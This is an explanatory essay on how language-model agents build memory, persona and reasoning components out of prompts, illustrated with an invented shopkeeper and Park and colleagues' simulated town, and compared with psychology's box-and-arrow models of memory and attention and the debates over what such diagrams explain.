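# Memory, personality and reasoning components in language-model agents, and the box-and-arrow models of mind they resemble

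## Language models, prompts and agent components

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the answers. Some agents write software or run errands for their users. Others play human roles, such as a pharmacist in a simulated town or a volunteer in a simulated psychology experiment. Programmers often build these agents from parts named after psychological concepts, such as memory, personality, reflection and planning. Diagrams of the parts look much like the box-and-arrow diagrams psychologists have used to depict the human mind since the 1950s. Whether the resemblance means anything depends partly on what the parts are made of, which is simpler than their names suggest.

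### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called *tokens*, are words or fragments of words, roughly four characters each in English. The text that a program gives the model in one call is the *prompt*. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model predicts again until the answer is complete. Together, these predictions define a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible continuations y of a prompt x. The distribution depends on the model's *weights*, the many numbers set by training.

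*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Nothing in the formula refers to earlier calls. Every call starts from scratch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, and the model has only its weights and the prompt to work from.

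Chatbots can follow a conversation because the software around the model silently puts the earlier exchanges into each new prompt. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, describes how the prompt therefore grows with every exchange. Claude can also write out some reasoning before it answers, but Anthropic's software strips that reasoning from later prompts, except in the middle of a task that uses tools. So when a user asks Claude why it gave its last answer, the model receives the answer again but not the reasoning that led to it.

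Whatever an agent "remembers" or "is" must therefore be in either the weights or the current prompt. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated woman, Alice, sees an apple and a banana on a table. If the prompt includes a note that Alice likes apples, the model will probably predict that she eats the apple. If another note says that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the model will probably predict that she eats the banana. If the banana is replaced with a plate, the prompt doesn't need a note that plates are inedible, because the weights already cover that.

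The weights supply general knowledge, and the prompt supplies current facts about Alice. A programmer could also train facts about Alice into the weights, as Leibo and colleagues discuss, but builders of simulated people have mostly worked on the prompt instead. A file of Alice's memories affects her behaviour only when a program copies part of it into a prompt.

### Choosing what goes into the prompt

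The *context window* is the most text a model can handle in one call, including its answer. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5's window as one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Early GPT models had windows of about 4,000 tokens. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, where a single character's full record of experiences did not fit in the model's window.

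An agent's history might now fit in the context window, at least for a while. But even a large window keeps nothing after the session ends, so *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that long windows don't make stored memory obsolete. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text gets longer, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that a fact's presence in the window does not guarantee that the model can retrieve it. The survey of agent memory also cites experiments from 2024 in which a modest prompt with well-chosen passages beat a very long one on many tasks. Those experiments used older models, so the size of the advantage today is uncertain, but someone still has to choose what goes into the window.

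*Memorix* (2026) describes several ways that current agents get stored text into the prompt. The software pastes some files in whole before the agent starts, and the agent opens others when it needs them. Some systems also search a store of text for fragments similar to what the agent is working on.

That kind of search usually relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. Length here means geometric length, like that of an arrow on graph paper. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

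Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. The example below uses an invented shopkeeper, Greta Holm. Suppose the question "Is it worth staying open in this rain?" has the embedding (3, 4), and the stored note "Few customers come on wet evenings" has (4, 3). Both embeddings have length 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. Another note, "Greta's sister plays the violin", has the embedding (4, −3), so its similarity to the question is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The program pastes the first note into the prompt and leaves out the second.

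Similarity of subject is only a rough measure of usefulness, though. If a customer with a burst pipe has arranged to call at half past five, that matters a great deal to whether Greta should stay open, but a note about it might score poorly against a question about rain because its subject is plumbing.

### Personas, components and prompt chains

A *persona* is text describing the character the model should speak and act as. Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph persona for each of their 25 characters. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, and also covers his wife, his son and what he thinks of the neighbours. Their program splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories.

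A persona need not mention personality. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated participant random scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe people. A language model then wrote formative memories to match the scores, and the researchers threw the scores away. After that, the model was given each participant's personality only as memories, so "personality" and "memory" referred to the same text.

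A *component* is a named part of an agent that produces text for later prompts. The definition is loose because the parts vary. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the components of Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulating people and their surroundings, as ordinary program code combined with calls to a language model. A hunger component can use arithmetic alone to check how much a character has eaten and how recently. A self-reflection component asks the model "What kind of person am I?" and passes the answer on. Both produce a few lines of English. A Concordia character can have any number of components that supply such lines, and exactly one that turns them into an action.

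A *prompt chain* is a series of model calls in which the output of one call becomes part of the next prompt, in an order the programmer has fixed. The intermediate text affects later output because the model predicts from everything in the prompt, including sentences it has just produced. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on school mathematics problems. When researchers put worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, the model began to write out its own steps, and its score rose from 16% to 47%. Many of today's models write out steps without such examples because their training has rewarded it, whereas in a prompt chain the programmer chooses the steps.

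### A shopkeeper decides whether to close early

Greta Holm owns a hardware shop. It is a wet Thursday afternoon, and her assistant Tom asks whether she will close early. The program that runs Greta makes three calls to the same language model. (The answers here are made up, like Greta, but they are the kind that models give.)

The first call asks who she is. The program searches its stored notes about Greta, finds three that seem relevant, and sends this prompt:

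> Here are some statements about Greta Holm.
> Greta has run the hardware shop on Mill Street for nineteen years.
> Greta thinks a shop should keep the hours on its door.
> Greta once drove a heater across town to a customer whose boiler had failed.
> In two sentences, what kind of person is Greta?

The model outputs: "Greta is a dependable shopkeeper who takes pride in keeping her posted hours. She will put herself out for a customer in trouble."

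The second call asks about the situation, and draws on the events of the day:

> It is Thursday, 4.40 pm. The closing time on the door sign is 6 pm.
> It has rained heavily since noon. The last customer left at 3.15 pm.
> Mr Doyle rang at 2 pm. He has a burst pipe and will come for a clamp at about 5.30 pm.
> Tom has just asked Greta whether she will close early.
> In two sentences, what situation is Greta in?

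This time the answer is: "The rain has stopped trade, and Tom would like to go home. Mr Doyle is still due at half past five for a part he urgently needs."

For the third call the program pastes both answers into a new prompt and adds a question:

> Greta is a dependable shopkeeper who takes pride in keeping her posted hours. She will inconvenience herself to help a customer in trouble.
> The rain has kept customers away, and Tom would like to go home. Mr Doyle is still due at half past five to collect a part he urgently needs.
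> Tom has asked Greta whether she will close early. What does Greta do?

The model answers: "Greta sends Tom home and keeps the shop open until Mr Doyle has been."

None of the notes say that Tom wants to go home. The model added this reasonable assumption in the second call and treated it as a fact in the third. An omission would carry forward in the same way. If the second answer had left out Mr Doyle, the third call would have contained no information about him, even though his telephone call was still in the program's records, and Greta might well have shut the shop.

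The three calls seem excessive here because a single prompt could have held so few notes. They make more sense for a character with thousands of notes, or for a researcher who wants to read or alter the middle steps. Park and colleagues' prompts are built in much the same way. When John Lin sees his son Eddy out for a walk, the program combines a summary of John, the time, what John saw, and a summary of John's memories of Eddy, then adds a question about whether John should react. The model generated a suggestion that John could ask Eddy about the music he was composing.

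### The same example as boxes and arrows

Give each of Greta's three calls a box, and draw an arrow wherever text passes from one place to another:

```
notes about Greta --> WHO SHE IS -----+
                                      +--> DECISION --> what Greta does
today's events ----> HER SITUATION ---+
```

If the program also stores the decision as a new note, the drawing needs one more arrow, from the decision back to the notes about Greta. With the labels changed to "self-concept", "appraisal of the situation" and "choice of action", the drawing could pass for a figure in a psychology textbook. The resemblance is partly deliberate, because the three steps follow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's model of how people act: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person I am, and what such a person does in such a situation. Vezhnevets, Agapiou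 and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, adopted those questions when they first built Concordia. They also remarked that "arrow and box" theories of deliberate thought are easy to write as components.

An arrow in Greta's diagram stands for a program copying text, which anyone can check by reading the program, whereas an arrow in a psychologist's diagram is a hypothesis about what passes between processes that nobody can observe directly. Greta's boxes are also less separate than they look, because one network with one set of weights generates the text in all three.

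People disagree about what the resemblance amounts to, and van Duijn and colleagues call it a matter for debate whether the model or the program around it does the "self-reflecting" in an agent that has such a component. Four views recur:

1. Components are a practical way to keep a simulated character consistent over time.
2. An agent with components is a cognitive architecture, a running program that fixes the memories and control cycle of a whole mind.
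3. Components are psychological theories in a form that a computer can run.
4. Components are text given to one predictor, whatever names their builders choose for them.

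## Box-and-arrow models of the mind and how they are tested

A *box-and-arrow model* is a theory that divides a mental ability into stores and processes and shows what passes between them. Psychologists can't observe mental processes directly, so they infer the boxes and arrows from what people do, such as how many digits they can repeat, which words of a list they forget, and how much longer they take to answer a harder question. The diagram shows which boxes connect, in which direction, and what each one does. It isn't a map of the brain, and the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf points out in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* that the shape of a box and the length of an arrow mean nothing.

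### Broadbent's filter

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent published one of the first of these diagrams in *Perception and Communication* (1958). He wanted to explain how people listen to one voice while another is talking. In one kind of experiment, a listener with headphones hears three digits in the left ear (say 7, 3, 4) and, at the same moments, three others in the right (2, 1, 5). Listeners find it easier to report all the digits from one ear and then the other (7, 3, 4, 2, 1, 5) than to report them in pairs as they arrived (7, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5).

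In Broadbent's diagram, sounds from both ears enter a short-term store, which holds them for a few seconds. A filter picks out the sounds that share a physical feature, such as the ear they came from or the pitch of the voice, and passes them to a channel that can handle only a little information at a time. From there they can reach long-term memory or lead to a response. If a listener reports the left ear's digits first, the right ear's digits stay in the store and the filter has to switch ears only once. Reporting pair by pair takes five switches, and Broadbent supposed that each switch takes time, during which the digits still in the store fade.

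Most of the arrows in this diagram carry information about sounds, but one carries a control signal back to the filter and changes what it selects. Catherine Stinson (2013), in *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, distinguishes diagrams of data flow from diagrams of control flow. The difference is easy to miss because both use the same arrows.

Suppose someone reads a telephone number off a card and crosses the room to dial it. This can be drawn as a data-flow diagram or a control-flow diagram, and neither can be derived from the other. The data-flow diagram shows the forms the number takes, from printed digits to the sounds of their names to finger movements. An arrow from A to B means that B receives something A produced. The control-flow diagram shows the steps: reading the card, repeating the number, checking that it is still remembered, and returning to the card if it isn't.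 An arrow from A to B means that B happens after A, sometimes only if a condition is met.

Later experiments led to changes in Broadbent's filter model. In 1959 Neville Moray found that about a third of listeners noticed their own name in the ear they were ignoring, which they couldn't have done if the filter blocked that ear completely. Anne Treisman kept the filter in her model but had it weaken the ignored message instead of blocking it.

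### Atkinson and Shiffrin's stores and control processes

Most psychology students first meet box-and-arrow models through a 1968 chapter on memory by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin. John Wixted (2023), in *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*, introduces a reprint of the chapter and corrects the version in the textbooks. The diagram has three main boxes:

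```
senses --> SENSORY REGISTER --> SHORT-TERM STORE <--> LONG-TERM STORE
                  |                                         ^
                  + - - - - - - - - (?) - - - - - - - - - - +
```

The sensory register briefly holds an almost complete copy of what has just reached the senses. For vision, the copy lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. George Sperling tested this by flashing a grid of letters and then signaling which row to report. If the signal came at once, people reported that row accurately. They hadn't known which row to expect, so all of the rows must still have been available. If the signal came later, they had lost much of the row.

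Information in the short-term store lasts longer, about 15 to 30 seconds for words and other verbal material. Atkinson and Shiffrin relied partly on an experiment in which people heard three consonants and then counted backwards by threes, which kept them from repeating the letters to themselves. After 15 to 18 seconds they recalled the letters only about 8% of the time. The long-term store is relatively permanent, although other information can alter its contents or make them hard to find.

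Atkinson and Shiffrin used arrows to show information being copied from one store to the next, with the original staying where it was until it decayed. When someone reads the word "cow", the sound of the word enters the short-term store, and an associated word such as "milk" may be copied there from the long-term store. They drew the arrow from the sensory register to long-term memory as a dashed line because they didn't know whether information could pass directly between the two.

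Atkinson and Shiffrin distinguished the three stores, which are fixed *structures*, from *control processes*, which a person can choose to use, such as repeating a number, linking it to a familiar date, or searching memory in a certain order. They compared the structures to a computer's hardware and built-in programs, and the control processes to programs the user writes. So the arrow into the long-term store shows only that information can take that route. How much of it does, and in what form, depends on what the person does with it.

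In their chapter, Atkinson and Shiffrin wrote of "various short-term stores", including a visual one, though their own experiments used a verbal one. They called their diagram a general framework and built precise models of particular tasks within it. Textbooks often give the model a single, purely verbal short-term store and then report that later research proved it wrong, which Wixted also taught until he read the chapter.

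### Baddeley and Hitch's working memory

Atkinson and Shiffrin called the short-term store a person's "working memory", meaning that people also think with it. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch noticed that there was little evidence for this, and in *Working Memory* (1974) they tested it by keeping people's short-term memory busy during other tasks. In the reasoning task, for example, a person saw a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", followed by the letters AB, and had to press a button for true or false.

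If reasoning depends on the short-term store, it should fail when the store is full. Holding one or two letters in mind did not reliably change how fast people reasoned. Reciting six random digits, close to the most that many people can hold, slowed them a good deal, but they could still reason. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the store for digits was only one part of working memory.

Baddeley and Hitch proposed a small store for speech sounds, now called the *phonological loop*, in which words fade unless the person silently repeats them. A *central executive* with limited capacity does the more demanding work of loading the loop, retrieving items from it and reasoning. They also suspected there was a separate store for visual material, later called the *visuospatial sketchpad*. In 2000 Baddeley added an *episodic buffer*, which holds combinations of different kinds of information, such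 as the colour and shape of an object.

These boxes exchange information, such as the sound of a word, and control signals, such as one from the executive that starts silent repetition. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) uses light arrows for information that passes automatically and dark arrows for transfers that the executive directs. It adds that practice can make a controlled process automatic, so a dark arrow may later become a light one.

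### Changing one ability and leaving another alone

The usual reason for drawing two memory stores instead of one is a *dissociation*, in which something changes one ability but has little or no effect on another.

People who hear a list of words and recall them in any order do best on the first few and the last few. Psychologists call these advantages *primacy* and *recency*. If the last words are still in a short-term store when recall begins, a short delay should remove their advantage, while the first words, already in long-term memory, should keep theirs. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested this in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, their participants were enlisted men from the US Army, and the delay experiment used lists of 15 words. Some participants recalled the list at once, and others first counted aloud for 10 or 30 seconds.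 The recency effect disappeared as the delay grew, and the primacy effect remained, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2018).

Recall of the early items can also be affected separately. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* (Santos, 1971) varied the length of the list and how meaningful the items were. Both seemed to affect recall of the early items, while a delay affected only the late ones. A single dissociation might only mean that one task is more easily disrupted than the other. Two disturbances with opposite effects, a pattern psychologists call a *double dissociation*, are much harder to explain that way.

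Brain injuries provide another double dissociation. Brenda Milner studied patients who had lost tissue in and around the hippocampus, on the inner side of the brain's temporal lobes. They could repeat a string of digits normally and keep it in mind for minutes by rehearsing it, but they lost it once something interrupted them. They formed almost no new long-term memories. Atkinson and Shiffrin thought this was perhaps the most convincing evidence for two stores, though they worried that there were few such patients and that the patients' brains had been abnormal before surgery.

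Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice (1969) described a man, known as K.F., with the reverse problem, and a second paper on him followed in 1970. K.F. could repeat only about two digits, but his long-term memory was sound. Baddeley and Hitch stressed that he also had no general difficulty with learning or comprehension.

K.F.'s case is good evidence that the stores are separate, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual account of how they connect. If everything must pass through the short-term store to reach long-term memory, a man whose short-term store barely works should learn very little. In the 1968 diagram, information might still reach long-term memory by the dashed route or through a visual short-term store that the injury spared. Wixted suggests that someone who can link new material to things they already know needs to hold it only briefly. Baddeley and Hitch's model explains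 the case more directly, as damage to the phonological loop that leaves the central executive intact.

### When the dissociation is right and the label is wrong

Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment is a standard exhibit for the short-term store, so it's a little awkward that Baddeley and Hitch found evidence against the standard reading of it. They had people hold six digits in mind while hearing a list of words. If the digits and the last few words compete for the same small store, recency should suffer. It was virtually unchanged, and it was the earlier words that people forgot. Baddeley and Hitch's summary of their experiments has the same pattern throughout:

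| What people had to do | Reasoning | Comprehension | Earlier words in a list | Last words in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember one to three extra items | No effect | No effect | Slightly worse | No effect |
| Remember six extra items | Worse | Worse | Worse | No effect |
| Deal with similar-sounding material | Worse | Worse | Better | No effect |
| Keep repeating an irrelevant word | Worse | Not studied | Worse | No effect |

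The recency effect also appears where a short-term store couldn't produce it. Baddeley gave people twelve anagrams, allowing up to a minute for each, and then unexpectedly asked them to recall the solutions. They remembered the most recent ones best, even though most of those words should already have faded from a 30-second store.

However, *The fractionation of human memory* reports that patients with very short digit spans also show a weaker recency effect, as the older theory would predict. A filled delay does remove recency from an ordinary list, and different factors affect recall of early and late words. It is much less certain what recall of the late words depends on. A dissociation can show that two results have different causes without showing that either cause is the one named in the model.

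### Adding up reaction times

Dissociations are well suited to identifying separate memory stores. Saul Sternberg proposed the *additive-factors method* in 1969 to look for separate steps in a process that takes less than a second.

Imagine that a woman memorises a few digits. Another digit appears on a screen, and she presses a key to say whether it was in her set. Perhaps she first identifies the digit and then compares it with the ones she memorised. Smudging the digit ought to slow identification, and a larger set ought to mean more comparisons. Here are some invented average times, in milliseconds:

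| | Two digits memorised | Four digits memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 440 | 520 |
| Smudged digit | 500 | 580 |

Smudging the digit adds 60 milliseconds whichever set she memorised, and the larger set adds 80 whether or not the digit is smudged. The total time is T = I + C + R, where I is the time for identification, C for comparison and R for everything else. If smudging changes only I and set size changes only C, the two increases must add up, so a smudged digit with the larger set takes 440 + 60 + 80 = 580 milliseconds.

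Now suppose the last figure were 640. The two changes together would add 60 milliseconds more than the sum of their separate increases, so both must affect some step in common. She may be comparing the smudged image itself with each digit in memory. If each comparison takes 40 milliseconds for a clear digit and 70 for a smudged one, and everything else takes 360, the four times are 440, 520, 500 and 640, as observed.

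Sternberg's reasoning assumes that each step finishes before the next starts. James McClelland showed in 1979 that overlapping steps, each passing partial results to the next, can also produce nearly additive times. Additive times are therefore evidence for separate steps, but not proof, and they don't show what the steps do or which comes first.

Two of Baddeley and Hitch's experiments illustrate the same logic with real data. In one, people heard six letters, judged a sentence, then recalled the letters. Among those told that a judgement would count only if they recalled every letter, the letters raised the average judgement time from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds. The delay was about the same for easy and difficult sentences, so Baddeley and Hitch suspected that people had spent the two seconds fixing the letters in memory before they began on the sentence. If so, the delay is not strong evidence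 that memory and reasoning share a resource.

In the next experiment, people had to recite aloud throughout. They averaged 2.79 seconds in silence, 3.13 while repeating "the", 3.22 while repeatedly counting from one to six, and 4.27 while reciting six random digits. This time the difficult sentences were slowed more than the easy ones, as one would expect if remembering and reasoning compete when they happen at the same time. Each of these results came from only twelve students, so the lack of an interaction in the earlier experiment is fairly weak evidence. Still, no one could have distinguished the two explanations from the average slowing alone.

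### What kind of explanation a diagram gives

Robert Cummins described the general strategy, *functional analysis*, in 1975. It explains an ability by breaking it into simpler abilities and showing how they are organised. For example, a factory can build a car although no worker on the assembly line can, because each worker does one manageable job and the line puts the jobs in the right order. Cummins thought that an analysis explains more when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original ability and different in kind, and when more of the original ability comes from how they are organised.

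By this measure, the phonological loop is a good analysis. Neither a fading memory trace nor silent speech can hold a telephone number until someone dials it, but the two together can. "The executive decides what to do next" is a poor explanation of how people decide what to do next, because it just assigns that ability to one component.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis still needs details about the brain to complete it. A mechanistic explanation describes a thing's parts, what they do and how they are arranged. For example, biologists explain a nerve impulse by the movement of charged atoms through channels in the cell's membrane. Piccinini and Craver regard a functional analysis as a *mechanism sketch*, a mechanistic explanation with some of the structural details missing. In their view, the sketch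 becomes a full explanation once neuroscientists supply those details, and psychology and neuroscience both describe the same mechanisms.

Weiskopf disagrees. He grants that most current box diagrams are sketchy. A psychologist can add detail by specifying what a store holds, in what form, and what removes it, or a neuroscientist can describe the cells underneath. Weiskopf argues that the psychological detail may be enough. Economists explain what a central bank does by its effects on lending and interest rates, and people don't generally consider the explanation incomplete because it doesn't locate "the market". In the same way, a theory might distinguish beliefs from desires, and the distinction could be real whether the brain keeps them in separate stores or together with different tags.

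Piccinini and Craver allow that a part of a mechanism may be spread so widely through the brain that nobody could describe it neatly. Weiskopf objects that if anything can count as a part, it is hard to think of a complex system that wouldn't count as a mechanism, and we learn very little by calling the mind one.

Stinson also rejects the sketch view. She compares how psychologists developed models of attention filters with how biologists developed models of the sodium channel, a kind of filter in the membrane of nerve cells. The biologists gradually filled in physical parts, while the psychologists refined the model they had, as Treisman did when she changed the function of Broadbent's filter. This suggests that psychologists weren't trying to complete a sketch of the brain, though it doesn't rule out that they would have learned more by trying.

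The two views differ less than they seem to, because Weiskopf also holds that a good cognitive model captures real causes and that evidence from the brain can count for or against it. On either view, a diagram that fits the data without getting the causes right is no use.

### Vague boxes, missing rules and too many diagrams

Psychologists have criticized box-and-arrow diagrams for nearly as long as they have drawn them. The easiest part to criticize is the central executive, which critics called a label for a *homunculus*, a little person in the head who does the thinking that the theory was supposed to explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to accept homunculi as long as each was less intelligent than the whole. Hitch and colleagues concede that their model at first included little detail about the executive, but defend it as a way to draw attention to the problem of control.

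Allen Newell, a psychologist and a founder of artificial intelligence, made a broader complaint in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were asking about them, such as whether memories decay or interfere with each other. He doubted that another thirty years of this work would produce a science of the mind. The questions never seemed to get settled, and he thought this was partly because the diagrams showed the operations but left out the *control structure*, the rules for which operation happens when.

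Newell's main example was Atkinson and Shiffrin's chapter, which he admired. It describes the stores carefully, but Atkinson and Shiffrin chose a new set of control processes for each experiment. With that much freedom, somebody can always think of another way people might have done the task. Newell illustrated this with the experiment with digits in both ears. Broadbent had attributed the results to the time the filter takes to switch. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, Arthur Wingfield and Dennis Byrnes offered another explanation, which Newell didn't expect to be final either. They showed that the results also follow if every digit fades at the same rate and the two orders of report differ only in how long they keep digits waiting.

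He suggested three remedies: build models complete enough to perform the experimental task themselves, study every aspect of one complicated task such as chess, or write a single program that does many different tasks. For the missing rules he favoured a *production system*, a set of if-then rules that act on the contents of a working memory. This idea became the basis of the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R.

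The working-memory model illustrates the freedom that worried Newell. Experiments gave little support to the 1974 idea that the executive divides its capacity between storing and processing, so Baddeley removed its storage. The model then couldn't explain how people repeat long sentences, which have far more words than the loop can hold, so he added the episodic buffer. Each change was reasonable, but a model is hard to refute if theorists can always add another box to it.

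Diane Beck and John Clevenger object to dividing the mind into boxes. *The folly of boxology* (2017) replies to Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016), who had argued that what people believe or want doesn't change what they see, a claim close to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of self-contained mental modules. Beck and Clevenger think the question presupposes a "discrete, stage-like model of the mind" that evidence from the brain doesn't support. They cite, among other studies, one in which recognising a picture altered activity in the parts of the cortex that handle the earliest stages of vision.

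If Weiskopf is right, neuroscientists can't refute a box merely by failing to locate it in the brain. Feedback of this sort is a more serious problem, because it concerns the arrows. Sternberg's method works only if each step finishes before the next begins. If later steps constantly change what earlier ones are doing, the times can't be interpreted in the way the method requires. Feedback is less of a threat to the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which rests mostly on evidence from patients and from what people forget.

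### Why psychologists keep drawing them

Atkinson and Shiffrin's defenders reply that there may be no general rules of control to write down, since what people do depends so much on the task. The Psychonomic Society's *#AS50*, an essay for the model's fiftieth anniversary, describes an experiment by Brad Wyble and colleagues that supports this. People briefly saw three numbers and a letter, and had to say where the letter was. On one trial the experimenters unexpectedly asked which letter it had been. When this happened on the first trial, 60% got it right, but on the fiftieth only 30% did, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People had apparently learned not to keep the letter's identity because they never needed it. A fixed diagram of the memory stores wouldn't predict that without an extra assumption about people's goals.

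The essay also separates a framework from the models built on it. To get exact predictions, Atkinson and Shiffrin had to add assumptions, such as that items move into long-term memory at a constant rate. If such a model fails, the fault may lie in the added assumption and not in the stores. That is fair, but by the same reasoning the framework gets less credit when a model succeeds.

Hitch and colleagues compare their diagram to a map that shows only the continents. They left it incomplete on purpose, to suggest experiments before anyone knew enough for a detailed theory, and at least one of those experiments contradicted their own assumption. They had assumed that combining a colour and a shape into one object needs the central executive. If so, a distracting task such as counting backwards would harm memory for coloured shapes more than memory for colours or shapes alone, but it didn't.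 They got the same result with the colour and shape in different places, at different times, and with one of them spoken. They therefore redrew the diagram with arrows running directly from the other stores into the episodic buffer.

Newell's complaint is still debated. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes planning experiments together across a whole range of conditions, so that their results can be compared. Dunn and Shiffrin (2024) defend testing one thing at a time and call the proposal another attempt to automate scientific thinking.

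### What it takes to support a box

A box is well supported when experimenters can change it separately from the others and the change has the selective effects that the model predicted. The prediction matters as much as the selectivity. The recency effect was selective enough, but it did not shrink when people held six digits in memory, although the model predicted that it would.

The phonological loop does well by this standard. If people keep words in mind by silently repeating them, they should remember fewer long words than short ones, because long words take longer to say. Baddeley and Hitch report that people's recall of five-word lists got worse as the words went from one syllable to five. The effect should also vanish if people can't repeat the words to themselves, and it does when they have to keep saying something irrelevant. A visual task shouldn't interfere with the loop, and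 following a moving spot of light disrupted memory for images but not an equivalent verbal task. The evidence that the loop exists is better than the evidence about how it works, and psychologists still argue about whether the words in it fade with time or get lost in some other way.

The central executive has much weaker support because it is hard to disrupt without also disrupting other components. In 1974, Baddeley and Hitch wanted techniques that would block the executive while leaving the simpler stores free. Fifty years later, Hitch and colleagues still name executive control as the main problem for future research.

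## First view: components keep a simulated character consistent

On the first view, the only purpose of components is to help a language model play the same person from one hour to the next. A programmer who adds a memory component to a simulated character only needs it to make the character behave better. This is easier than what a psychologist has to do when adding a box to a diagram of the mind, which is to find evidence that something in people's minds matches it.

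The best-known example is Smallville, the town of 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Many later designs derive from it. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still score memories the way Smallville did.

### Believability as a goal

Park and colleagues wanted their characters to be *believable*. Designers of game characters use the word for an illusion of life, like a Disney character's, in which the character seems to make decisions and act on them. In a footnote, Park and colleagues explain that phrases such as "going to" a place are shorthand when applied to an agent, and that the behaviour does not "imply genuine agency".

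Game designers had wanted believable characters for decades. They usually write a character's behaviour by hand, as rules, which works well enough for The Sims. But nobody can write rules for everything that might happen in an open world, and a scripted character can't do anything its script leaves out. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, had produced superhuman players of StarCraft, where success means winning, but success is hard to define for everyday activities such as eating breakfast.

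Language models offered another way to simulate characters, because their training text describes so much ordinary human behaviour. Park and colleagues had uses in mind besides games, such as letting people rehearse a difficult conversation with a simulated person or letting designers try out a social media site before it had any members.

Believability depends on an audience, and Park and colleagues measured it by asking 100 people to rank characters' answers to interview questions. Answers from the complete design ranked higher than those from versions with components removed. The raters could look through a character's memories and notice contradictions, but they did not compare the character with a real person. A believable pharmacist may behave quite differently from actual pharmacists. Park later took up the harder problem of matching actual behavior, in simulations of real people.

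### What goes wrong with a single prompt

Klaus Mueller, one of the characters, is a sociology student. Suppose a program prompts the model for Klaus's next action, giving only his background and the time. The model has him eat lunch at noon, again at 12.30, and again at 1 pm. Each answer is sensible for the time of day, but the prompt doesn't include the fact that he has already eaten. Park and colleagues conclude that if a program is designed only to make a character believable in the moment, his behavior will stop being believable over time.

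Putting a few well-chosen memories in the prompt can produce a more specific answer than summarising everything that has happened to a character. Park and colleagues tried both with Isabella Rodriguez, a character who works at Hobbs Cafe, when they asked what she was passionate about. With the summary, the model produced a bland answer about collaborations, events and keeping the cafe clean. When the prompt contained selected memories instead, Isabella talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

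A character may choose poorly even with the right memories. When Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, his neighbour in the college dormitory, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories, although the two only ever passed each other. Maria Lopez would have been a better choice because she and Klaus both care about research, but no single observation recorded that shared interest.

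Park and colleagues added planning to deal with the lunches, retrieval for Isabella's bland answer, and reflection for Klaus's choice of friend. Their reasoning depends on examples they picked themselves, not on a theory of the mind. These examples show that a component can help but not how often it does.

### The persona and the memory stream

The phrases from the persona paragraph become the first entries in a character's *memory stream*, a list of everything the character has observed, planned or concluded. Each entry contains a sentence and the times the program created and last retrieved it.

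Most entries are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The game supplies them by sending each agent a description of whatever is within its visual range. In Park and colleagues' released code, one setting limits how many nearby events an agent can take in at once, and another stops it from recording an event that is already among its latest memories. Without the second setting, an agent that spent an hour beside a piano player could fill its stream with the same sentence.

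At regular intervals, the program searches the stream for the character's "core characteristics", current occupation and feelings about recent progress in life. The model summarises the results under each heading, and the program adds the character's name, age and traits. Many later prompts use this summary instead of the original persona paragraph. So a character's description of himself can change as his memories accumulate, which is realistic up to a point.

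### How retrieval scores a memory

When the program needs memories for a prompt, it gives every entry in the stream a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

*Recency* is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It falls by half in about 138 hours, or nearly six days. Because h returns to zero at each retrieval, even an old memory stays easy to find if the program uses it often.

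*Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns to a memory when the program stores it. The program prompts the model to "rate the likely poignancy" of the memory on a scale where 1 is "purely mundane", like brushing teeth, and 10 is "extremely poignant", like a break-up. The model rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

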